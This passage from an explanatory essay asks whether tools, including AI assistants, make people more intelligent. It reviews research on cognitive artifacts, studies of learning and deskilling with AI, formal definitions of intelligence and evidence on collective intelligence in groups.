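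The psychologist Donald Norman explained how both descriptions can be true. His "Cognitive Artifacts" (1991) considers devices that maintain, display or operate on information. EduTech Wiki's *Cognitive artifact* gives calendars, to-do lists and a string around the finger as examples. In what Norman called the system view, an observer looks at the person and the device together and sees performance rise. In the personal view, the device has given the person a different task. Someone with a to-do list no longer has to remember the errands, but has to write the list, remember to look at it and understand the entries. The person and the list together hold more information, although the person may be remembering less.

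Hutchins is wary of treating cognitive artifacts as a class of objects. He thinks the term refers to processes that coordinate a person's skills with some structure in the world. For example, a to-do list doesn't help its owner remember anything if it's in a language they can't read.

### Six digits by six digits

Anyone who has learned long multiplication can work out 483,617 × 729,154 with a pencil in a few minutes. It takes 36 single-digit multiplications, with carrying, arranged in six rows, and then a long addition. The same problem takes 14 key presses on a calculator that can display all twelve digits of the answer, 352,631,270,018.

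Suppose the pencil takes four minutes and the calculator takes fifteen seconds. In the system view, the same numbers produce the same answer sixteen times faster, and that factor is the uplift. In the personal view, the user no longer does the multiplication. She copies digits, chooses the operation and, if she is careful, checks that the answer is plausible. For example, half a million times three-quarters of a million is 375 billion, so if her numbers are about that size, an answer near 35 billion would probably mean that she had missed a key.

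The calculator hasn't improved her arithmetic, as expected if the objection is right, but it has changed which of her abilities matter. Knowing the times tables is now almost irrelevant. She still needs a good sense of number, because someone with a poor one will accept 35 billion without question. The comparison is also between two tools, because a person working "by hand" still has a pencil. Without one, most people would never reach the answer, and the calculator would make the difference between succeeding and failing rather than a factor of sixteen.

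### Effects with a tool and effects of it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998) gives the example of a pianist using a metronome. Keeping better time while it ticks is an effect with the metronome, while ending up with a better sense of rhythm is an effect of it.

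The factor of sixteen is an effect with the calculator. Any change in the user's pencil arithmetic a year later, whether better or worse, would be an effect of the calculator. Salomon worried that students who flitted between loosely connected pages on the early web might start to organise their own knowledge in the same way. He called this effect the Butterfly Defect, but he had little evidence for it and posed it as a question.

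Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the person engaging mindfully with the tool. For example, *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) describes research in which students hardly ever used word processors to restructure an essay. They mostly corrected spelling and small points of style, and got nice printouts. Experienced writers did use them to restructure, but they had already been doing so, more painfully, by hand. Perkins called the belief that people will automatically take advantage of any tool within reach the "fingertip effect", and he thought the evidence showed it was a sham.

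The writers benefited from the software because of something they already knew. Taking away either the software or the knowledge would remove most of the benefit, so there is no obvious way to divide it between them. This counts against a simple version of the objection, in which the tool supplies all the gain.

Salomon and colleagues described two ways to think about ability in such a partnership. One is to assess how well the person and machine perform together, which allows intelligence to be a property of the joint system. The other is to assess the "cognitive residue", the educationally valuable change that stays with the person. A patient waiting for a diagnosis mainly wants the joint system to perform well, but a medical school also has to care about the residue, because its graduates will sometimes work without the machine or need to notice when it is wrong.

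Salomon wanted to keep both views. In a 1993 chapter, which New Learning Online's *Salomon on Distributed Cognition* reproduces in part, he described a diagnosis that a doctor reaches with an expert system as a joint product that nobody can credit to one partner alone. But he complained that theories of distributed cognition had dismissed the individual. He argued that each partner can grow, making the partnership more intelligent the next time they work together. If he is right, even someone who cares only about the joint system has a reason to find out how the person changes.

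### Taking the tool away

Research on pocket calculators provided early evidence on this question. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies in schools and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at pencil-and-paper mathematics. The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, when sustained use seemed to hinder basic skills. One plausible explanation is that a calculator does most harm when it does the work a pupil is supposed to be practising.

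A randomized experiment with GPT-4 supports that explanation. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They assigned classes to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chat interface, or with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving the answer. All the students then took an exam without help. During practice, the ordinary version raised grades by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In the exam, students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, but students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse.

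Everyone was learning new material, so the 17% probably means that students with the ordinary version learned less than the others, rather than that they forgot what they knew. The tutor version greatly improved students' results while they used it, but it neither helped nor harmed them much once they worked without it.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomized trial from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz taken afterwards without the assistant, and the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better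 than those who let it write the code. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more skilled or interested to begin with. The sample is also small, and a same-day quiz can't measure effects over a career.

To find out whether people lose a skill they already have, researchers need to test experts before and after they start using a tool. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did this in an observational study of colonoscopy at four centres in Poland. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. During the procedure, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and the AI system marks suspicious areas on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the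 648 examinations they did without AI.

A fall of six percentage points is large enough to worry about, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the centres carried out many more examinations in the second period. When doctors used AI in that period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier unaided rate. If lost skill were the only change, AI would have made up only half of the loss, even though it was meant to help doctors find more adenomas. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The study is a good reason to run a randomized trial on the same question, but it is weak evidence for any particular amount of deskilling.

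Unaided ability has also gone up. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from a carefully designed AI tutor and another in class, and the typical gain in test scores was more than twice as large with the tutor. The tests followed soon after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how long the advantage lasted.

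Professional Go provides observational evidence over a much longer period. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then improved after the program AlphaGo beat a leading player in 2016. The players had no AI help during these games, though they could study with AI between games. They also made more new moves after AlphaGo's win, which suggests they weren't just memorising the machine's openings.

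The clearest example of what a residue consists of comes from a trial with a much older tool, the abacus. Children who practise for long enough can calculate by moving the beads on an imagined abacus. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner et al., 2016) reports a three-year trial that randomly assigned 204 young pupils to this training or to extra conventional mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but the training didn't improve basic abilities such as working memory. The children had internalised the tool and could do new things without the physical abacus, but it is hard to argue that they had become generally more intelligent on the narrower definition.

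Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated from data on more than 600,000 people that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points. The studies relied mostly on natural comparisons, such as changes in the school leaving age, because it would be unethical to keep children out of school at random. Earlier work by Ritchie and others suggested that the gains are in particular skills rather than in whatever the tests have in common. Even so, if education counts as augmentation, as it does for Engelbart, these gains are the best evidence against the claim that cultural tools never change the person.

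So the second premise is false as a general claim. People who work with a tool can become better or worse at working without it, depending heavily on whether the tool replaces the part they need to practise. But the results also support the objection's distinction between capability and unaided ability. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did better with it and then worse without it, which couldn't happen if the two were the same.

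### One ability or many

The third premise assumes that learning, reasoning and solving new problems go together closely enough to share a name. The economist Robin Hanson mocked a similar assumption in his 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined somebody discovering a grand theory of "betterness" and using it to make everything better, including the ability to make things better. The idea sounds silly because betterness is mostly a word for what we want, and there is little reason to expect one discovery to cover everything we want. Hanson thought some people talked about intelligence in much the same way. He took the word to mean average ability across many mental tasks.

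If intelligence is just an average of performance across mental tasks, a tool that helps with enough of them raises that average and so makes its user more intelligent. A sceptic can call this conclusion trivial, but not false. It is also weaker than enthusiasts for composite intelligence might hope, because the average can rise when one task becomes instant, as multiplication did, while the person stays just as bad at everything else.

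In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals. A person with a capable mind and no arms or legs can think about escaping from a lion but can't do it. Vinding quotes a writer who describes the chip maker Intel as an existing superintelligence, and adds that this means a "super goal achiever". The sceptic has little reason to object to the claim in that form. Vinding even suggests that the output of the world economy measures a randomly chosen person's ability to achieve their goals far better than IQ does. This is plausible for comparing people in different centuries, although a single worldwide figure can't distinguish between two people alive today.

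Vinding also rejects the sceptic's contrast between intelligence and tools. He calls it "deeply problematic" because he regards cognitive abilities as tools too. In his view it is "tools all the way down", from molecules to brain structures to software, with no special ingredient called intelligence at any level. He still thinks that differences in IQ matter in many contexts.

In the multiplication example, the memorised times table is a cultural product that takes years to learn, and it does a job that a calculator can do. If both are tools, the instruction to hold a person's resources fixed doesn't specify which ones. The sceptic can answer that a convention is enough, such as counting only the resources a person would still have in an empty room. That works for comparing people, but it can't show that the times table is intelligence and the calculator isn't.

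### Replies to the objection

Some people think the question doesn't matter, because what happens in the world depends on capability. A bridge stands or falls regardless of whether the engineer or her software deserves the credit, and a rival who can break a code is dangerous even if he understands none of the mathematics. This seems right, and it is a good reason to measure capability directly, but not to call it intelligence. That word can mislead, because people tend to expect an intelligent system to cope with problems it hasn't met before, whereas a calculator makes its user superhuman at multiplication without helping them learn Portuguese any faster.

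A deeper reply is that people have always thought with tools, so the unaided mind is rarely found outside the laboratory. A 1930 monograph setting out Vygotsky's approach opened with Francis Bacon's line that the naked hand and intellect amount to nothing by themselves. Perkins makes the case in detail, contrasting the "person-solo" with the "person-plus", which is the person together with the immediate physical and social surroundings. He argues that when a student keeps good notes on the Norman Conquest, some of the learning is in the notebook.

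Perkins argued in his "equivalent access hypothesis" that thinking depends on what knowledge is available, what form it is in, and how easily the person can retrieve it and build on it. Like Clark and Chalmers, he thought that whether the knowledge was inside or outside the head made no difference in itself. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, relies on tables of material strengths, building regulations, drawings and software that rotates the design, and usually on a team. Perkins accused schools of a persistent campaign to turn the "person-plus", who works with such supports, back into a "person-solo", since they let pupils study with every kind of support and then take most of it away for the exam.

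This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that testing a brain without tools reveals its true intelligence. It is weaker against a sceptic who only wants to know what a particular tool changed, because that comparison can leave all the older tools in place. Perkins himself allowed that some concern with the person-solo is justified, and that a well-indexed notebook and a good memory each have advantages over the other.

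He also pointed out that people can rely on tools for decisions as well as for memory. Someone who assembles a stereo from clear instructions sensibly follows the leaflet instead of working out each next step. The more of these decisions a person leaves to a tool, the stranger it sounds to say that the tool has made them more intelligent, even if the person and tool together perform superbly.

Enthusiasts complain that sceptics keep changing what they mean by intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter repeated a version of this complaint in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), crediting the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever nobody has managed to do yet. If arithmetic was a sign of intelligence in 1900 but stopped being one when calculators became cheap, perhaps nothing that people do with machines will ever count as intelligent.

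Some of this redefinition is done in bad faith, or at least out of forgetfulness, but some of it comes from learning from experience. People who multiply well tend to be good at other intellectual work, so it was reasonable to treat multiplication as a sign of broader ability. Calculators multiply perfectly without that broader ability, and anyone who discovered this would be right to stop relying on the sign. A sceptic who wants to avoid the charge of moving the target has to say in advance which new problems a more intelligent system should be able to solve, and then accept the result if a person with a tool can solve them.

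### What survives of the objection

David Chalmers, who wrote with Clark about Otto's notebook, later suggested in "Verbal Disputes" (2011) that we can detect disputes that are only about words by banning the contested word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without the word "intelligence", both sides can accept that the calculator user gets the answer sooner and does less of the arithmetic. They could still disagree about how well she will do next year without the calculator, or on a problem it wasn't built for, but experiments can answer those questions.

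Better performance with a tool doesn't by itself show that a person has become more intelligent, because what they can do alone may have improved, declined or stayed the same. To find out, researchers have to test the person without the tool, both on the skill it helped with and on unfamiliar problems.

A stronger claim, that a person and a tool together can never be more intelligent than the person alone, doesn't follow from the premises, because they describe only what happens to the person. On the personal view, the user doesn't do the 36 multiplications, but the composite system still does them. On the narrower definition, which formal accounts try to make precise, a calculator adds little to the system's intelligence because it only makes one familiar operation easy.

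The cloud-seeding table is a much better candidate for a tool that makes a composite system more intelligent in the narrower sense, if any tool does. Participants who saw the facts in one small grid were nearly always right, while those who got the same facts one case at a time were usually wrong, and the problem was probably new to both groups. The main doubt is that Ward and Jenkins had already decided which four numbers mattered and where to put them in the grid. That is a large part of the reasoning, so the gain looks much more impressive if the system boundary excludes the two researchers.

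## What do formal definitions of intelligence say about a person with tools?

A definition of intelligence written as an equation should give a definite result for a person with a tool, because anyone can apply it to the same person with and without the tool. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and François Chollet have each proposed a definition precise enough to try. All three definitions measure a system by what it does, so none excludes composite systems from the start. They differ mainly in whether they divide the system's achievements by something, and if so by what.

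### Reward in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and summarizes them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. In one example, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins money for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess.

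Their formula adds up an agent's success in every environment of this kind:

*Υ*(*π*) = the sum, over every environment *μ* in *E*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *Υ*, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- *π* is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after any given history.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out a total reward above 1.
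- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, a number from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen idealised computer, the reference machine.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

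### Two tools for the same person

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple game of 2 bits with a weight of 1/4 and a complex game of 5 bits with a weight of 1/32. A person without tools can expect a reward of 0.6 in the simple game and 0.1 in the complex one. She can choose a tool that raises either reward to 0.9.

| | Reward in the simple game | Reward in the complex game | Universal intelligence | Change |
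|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.153 | |
| Tool for the complex game | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.178 | +16% |
| Tool for the simple game | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | +49% |

The tool for the complex game makes her nine times better at it but adds only a third as much to her score as the other tool does. The imbalance is far larger for real work. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 8 × 10^−31, and a full description of an architect's job would surely be much longer, so design software could make her the best architect alive and hardly change her score.

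Legg and Hutter accept a similar result for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. They rank it below a very basic program that records which actions have earned rewards after which observations, because the basic program can learn a little in almost any environment. A longer record improves the basic program further, since some environments require an agent to take its own last move into account, such as a game that rewards any move that differs from the previous one. By the same reasoning, Otto's notebook probably raises his universal intelligence more than a chess computer would.

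These rankings depend on the reference machine. Another machine might describe the complex game in 2 bits and the simple one in 5. The tool for the first game would then multiply the person's score by about 5.6, while the tool for the second would raise it by only 21%. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if the reference machine is constrained in some way. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem and had no elegant solution, but they expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It is hard to see why a tool should count for more because it helps with problems that have short descriptions.

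Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximate test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter had no experimental results for humans, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### What the formula leaves out

Legg and Hutter place no limits on what is inside the agent and say it could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room is a composite agent in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle used the case to argue that a system can seem intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that the performance of the whole system matters, regardless of whether the man understands.

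Whoever applies the formula still has to decide where the agent ends. If a calculator on the desk counts as part of the environment, the person using it is the same agent as before and has the same universal intelligence. If the calculator counts as part of the agent, there is a new agent with a new score. The formula applies equally well in both cases, so it can't determine where to draw the boundary.

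Legg and Hutter's definition also doesn't account for the resources an agent uses. A person with a pencil and a firm with a thousand employees get the same score if they earn the same rewards. Legg and Hutter left resources out deliberately. They argued that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not seem more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They also thought it would be odd to call a machine unintelligent because it relied on a new and vastly more powerful kind of computing. They still considered efficiency an important goal for AI research.

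The rat example is a good argument against dividing a measure of intelligence by brain size, but it is a less convincing argument for ignoring whether a person hired help, because commissioning a symphony doesn't obviously make someone more musical.

### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed measuring an agent by the outcome it achieves. His method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one achieved. Dividing that count by the number of possible outcomes gives *p*, the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. The agent's optimization power is log₂(1/*p*) bits.

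Suppose an architect has 1,048,576 possible floor plans to choose from. Working alone, she finds the 1,024th best. A random choice would do at least as well one time in 1,024, so her optimization power is 10 bits. With search software she finds the best plan, which raises her optimization power to 20 bits. Her bits double, while the chance of doing as well at random becomes 1,024 times smaller.

Robin Hanson commented that it wasn't yet clear how this differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter described wealth as a way to outsource intelligence, since people can buy a phone that clever engineers designed instead of inventing one. Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits in one domain were not intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A chess computer fails the cross-domain part, and a rich fool would presumably fail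 the efficiency part.

Bits can also be a poor guide to how much a tool has contributed. In the comments on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader compared two ways to write ten million binary digits. The first is to alternate ones and zeros throughout. Only two sequences do this, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second is to produce a music file that sounds good. Far more sequences would do that, so success is worth fewer bits, even though making the music takes some talent and alternating the digits takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that alternating digits seem easy because people immediately see a short program that produces them, and that a blind searcher would find the problem very hard. That is a fair defence of the measure, but it means that a trivial program can add millions of bits to what its user achieves.

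### Ten times the output for twenty times the resources

Suppose the architect, working alone, completes one design a week at a cost of £1,000. With software and hired drafters, she completes ten equally good designs a week for £20,000. Her output has risen tenfold and her resources twentyfold, so each design now costs £2,000, and the composite system is half as efficient as she was alone. It is also more capable, because she couldn't complete ten designs in a week alone, however much she was paid.

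The efficiency figure depends on the kind of output. If the designs are for ten separate sites and each is a 10-bit result, the bits add up to 100, also a tenfold rise. But if all the extra money goes into finding a single design that is ten times rarer, the gain is only log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, so optimization power rises by a third and efficiency falls to about a fifteenth of what it was.

This steep fall is a poor measure of how clever the search was, because someone who tries plans at random needs about twice as many attempts for each extra bit. Bits per attempt therefore decline as the search goes on, even if the searcher never changes. Yudkowsky soon conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind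 was probably better designed.

He suggested that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. The architect alone and the architect with her drafters use different resources, so this ordering doesn't rank them. With the same £20,000 and twenty weeks to work alone, she would produce twenty designs and beat the composite on everything except time. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether time counts as a resource.

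Hanson preferred to describe a system's output as a function of its inputs, as economists do for a factory, and to ask how much output changes when one input changes. Yudkowsky objected that this needs prices for unlike inputs, and that taking those prices from the market makes it impossible to ask, "How smart is a human economy?" He has a point about whole economies, but market prices are good enough for one architect because her purchases barely affect them. Hanson's approach also shows which addition made the difference.

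### Learning new skills

Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to treating skill itself as intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The calculation takes account of three things. Priors are what the system already has when it starts, experience is what it takes in while learning, and generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised. Leaving out some weights, the score for each task has the form

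generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

for a given level of skill, averaged over the tasks. Chollet controls for priors and experience because someone with an unlimited supply of either can build a system that performs brilliantly and has almost no ability to cope with anything new. In effect, skill can be bought. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it.

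With the task, target skill and difficulty held fixed, a tool makes the composite system more intelligent only if it saves more experience than it adds in priors. Suppose a trainee architect has 10 units of relevant prior knowledge and needs 40 units of practice to reach a certain skill in reading site surveys, so the denominator is 50. A diagram containing 15 units of relevant information cuts the practice to 10 units. If the diagram counts as part of the system, the denominator falls to 35 and the score rises by 43%. A fuller diagram containing 40 units would raise the denominator to 60 and lower the score, even if the trainee still needed only 10 units of practice.

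A calculator is unlikely to meet this condition for multiplication because the knowledge it needs is already built in. Money and computing power don't appear in the denominator of Chollet's score, so using more of either doesn't lower it. The score therefore can't be calculated from the architect's invoices, and her tenfold output isn't evidence about it unless she and her drafters had to learn something new.

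### What does a system with the internet already know?

Priors are much harder to specify when the composite system includes the internet. In principle, only information relevant to the task counts, so unrelated web pages don't lower the trainee's score. But to know how much is relevant, an examiner would have to know what is online about reading site surveys, including worked answers that nobody involved has found yet. If a page contains the full solution, finding it shows that the system can search but gives little evidence about whether it can generalise.

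It is also unclear whether a page the trainee reads halfway through the work is a prior or experience. It is a prior if the system includes the internet, since the page was there from the start, and experience if the system doesn't. Because the formula adds priors and experience together, the label might matter little if someone could measure the relevant information correctly and count it only once. In practice, an examiner who counts everything available will get a very different total from one who counts only the pages the trainee opened.

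The experience also belongs to other people. Someone may have spent thirty years learning what the trainee reads in ten minutes on a web page about site surveys. Chollet was concerned that the developers of an AI system can solve problems on its behalf, and wanted tests that were new to the developers as well as to the system. By that reasoning, a test for a person with the internet would have to be new to everyone who had posted anything useful online. Even a problem that met this standard would probably stop meeting it a few days later, once somebody had posted the answer.

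Legg and Hutter asked in passing whether a library or the internet is intelligent because it contains so much knowledge. They answered that information counts as knowledge only if it can be used for a range of purposes. That seems right, and it also explains why two people with the same internet connection can form very different composite systems.

### Learning and competence

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, although the child may be incompetent and the expert may have stopped learning. Drexler thinks learning and competence can be separated in principle and in practice.

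His distinction explains much of the disagreement between the formulas. Yudkowsky's bits measure competence at the moment of the test, while Chollet's score measures learning. Legg and Hutter's formula mixes the two, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns. A composite system can easily improve in one without the other. For example, a calculator adds competence at once, while a good tutor adds little until the pupil has learned something.

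Drexler also points out that the ability to learn is itself a capability. The AI services he describes include developing new services, and an architect can already pay a software firm to build a tool for a problem she has never faced. A composite system that can reliably do this has become better at acquiring skills, even if each person in it learns no faster than before. Having this ability is a better reason to call the composite more intelligent than having any single finished tool, though the cost of the firm's work still matters under Yudkowsky's definition, and the firm's prior knowledge still matters under Chollet's.

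### Testing the person and the tool together

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked on tests that could apply to very different kinds of systems. In his C-Test, as Legg and Hutter describe it, people or machines continue sequences such as a, d, g, j, and each item is graded by a computable measure of complexity. His 2014 paper with two colleagues on "universal psychometrics" covers any cognitive system, individual or collective, biological, artificial or hybrid, which would include a person with a computer and a team of freelancers.

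Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold later used the term "AI extenders" for AI systems that are tightly coupled with a person's thinking. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that taking an extender away would remove the enhanced abilities it provides. For AI, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) prefers this idea to Clark and Chalmers's conditions, because the user doesn't have to trust an extender automatically. It describes automatic trust as the main way that teams of people and AI fail. Under the formulas, too, a person who accepts bad advice can earn less reward with a tool than without it.

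Another approach is to measure how the work is divided. *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation* (2022) describes a factor, proposed by Fulbright, that divides the cognitive work done by machines by the work done by humans. It is zero for a person working alone and above 1 when the machines do more than the people. But the factor can rise without limit as the person does less, even if the result never improves, so it measures dependence more than intelligence.

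*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view of tools. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human psychological tests to score AI in ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

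The researchers warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. A search engine, for example, can make up for unreliable recall and hide the lack of a memory that grows with experience. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also worries about systems that "fake persistence" by looking things up. He adds that equal weights handle such gaps poorly, because a system that can't retain anything between sessions loses only ten points.

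Otto's notebook is a capability contortion by this standard, because it gets him to the museum while hiding the fact that he can't form the memory himself. Clark and Chalmers would answer that the notebook is his memory. A doctor assessing his disease needs to test him without the notebook, but a friend who wants to know whether he will turn up needs to consider what he can do with it.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) criticizes testing AI without tools, much as Perkins criticized school exams, and concludes that intelligence belongs to the expanded system of individual and tool. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes further, arguing that only an agent in a context can be intelligent, and that we therefore shouldn't expect much from comparisons between agents. That conclusion is too pessimistic here, because comparing one person with and without one tool keeps most of the context the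 same.

A test designed for people may not work once they have tools. Legg and Hutter note that human intelligence tests assume the subject isn't just a collection of programs for answering test questions. A person who brings such a collection into the exam could get an excellent score that doesn't predict how they would do on other problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats the comparability of memory, tools and prompting as an open question for psychological definitions of AGI. The scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues stops at 100%, roughly where a well-educated adult should already be, so it can show a tool compensating for a deficit but not making an able person superhuman.

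### When a better-equipped person counts as more intelligent

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a better-equipped person is more intelligent if the tool is part of the agent and raises the weighted total of rewards, regardless of the resources used. Yudkowsky's definition requires the improvement to extend across domains and be worth the resources, or at least appear when the resources are held equal. Chollet's requires the person and tool together to learn new skills with less total help from priors and experience.

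Hendrycks and colleagues require the missing ability itself, so a tool that works around the gap isn't enough. This is close to the psychological form of the objection, which requires a change in the person.

A calculator improves the first score by a negligible amount and has little effect on the others outside arithmetic. A notebook, a good method for drawing diagrams or a team that can build new tools could more plausibly raise the scores, because each can help with problems nobody had in mind when it was created. None of the formulas implies that a composite system's intelligence grows in proportion to its output, so it would be a mistake to use any of them to count the architect with ten designs and half her former efficiency as ten times more intelligent.

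## Do groups and human-machine teams have a general ability of their own?

Psychologists who test people have mostly given many people many different tasks, looked at how the scores correlate, and only then decided whether there is anything general to measure. The formal definitions instead base the score on a prior idea of what intelligence is. Researchers can apply the psychologists' method to teams, or to people with computers, as long as there are enough of them to compare.

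### One score from many tasks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others, even when the tasks have little in common. Scores on different tasks could easily have been unrelated, or people who practised one task might have done worse on the others because they neglected them.

To extract a general factor, a researcher first calculates the correlation between each pair of tasks, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. The researcher then finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between the people tested. If there are *k* tasks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, that total accounts for

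(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

of the variation. Five unrelated tasks give 20%, because the best total can do no better than follow one of them. Five tasks with correlations of 0.28 give 42%. But ten tasks with the same correlations give only 35%, so a percentage from a short battery looks more impressive than the same relationship in a long one.

A general factor for composite systems would support treating each one as a single intelligence, because psychologists accept the same kind of evidence for people. It could also let a short test predict how a team would do on work it hadn't tried. Researchers could then measure whether organisations are good at nearly everything, which Muehlhauser doubts.

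A general factor doesn't by itself show that groups have an ability of their own, though. If clever members make a group good at everything, a factor will appear even if the group adds nothing. Companies would probably show one too, because rich companies can afford good people in every department. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out over a century ago that a general factor can also arise from many small, independent abilities, if each task draws on a large number of them and the tasks share many of the same ones. So the case for a group intelligence depends heavily on whether the members' own abilities explain the factor.

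### Groups of two to five people

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested this on 699 people. In their first study, they randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, who worked together for up to five hours. Each member first took an individual intelligence test. The groups then brainstormed, solved visual matrix puzzles, made a joint moral judgement, planned a shopping trip, typed a text together and, finally, played checkers against a computer.

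The average correlation between the five group tasks was 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the second for 18%. Woolley and colleagues called the first factor *c*, by analogy with *g*, psychologists' term for general intelligence in individuals, and noted that 43% is in the middle of the usual range for individual tests. That comparison is generous because there were only five tasks. When they used a method that excludes variation specific to one task, the first factor's share fell to 31%.

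The prediction is better evidence of a general group ability than the percentage. A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with how well it played checkers, a task not used to calculate the score. The members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18 with the checkers result and 0.19 with *c*, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and gave similar figures, 44% for the first factor and 20% for the second. The final task this time was an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did it alone, individual intelligence predicted the result moderately well, with a correlation of 0.33. Among groups, the members' average intelligence correlated with the result at 0.18, which was again not significant, while *c* remained a good predictor.

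With only 40 groups, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5. Random assignment also makes the groups' averages vary less than individual scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Combining the two studies narrows the range. In the combined data, the correlation between average member intelligence and *c* was 0.15, just large enough to be statistically significant, and the correlation for the highest-scoring member was 0.19.

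Groups with a higher *c* tended to have members who were better at judging people's emotions from photographs of their eyes and who took more equal turns in conversation. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women in the sample scored higher on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict *c*.

### Smart groups or smart members?

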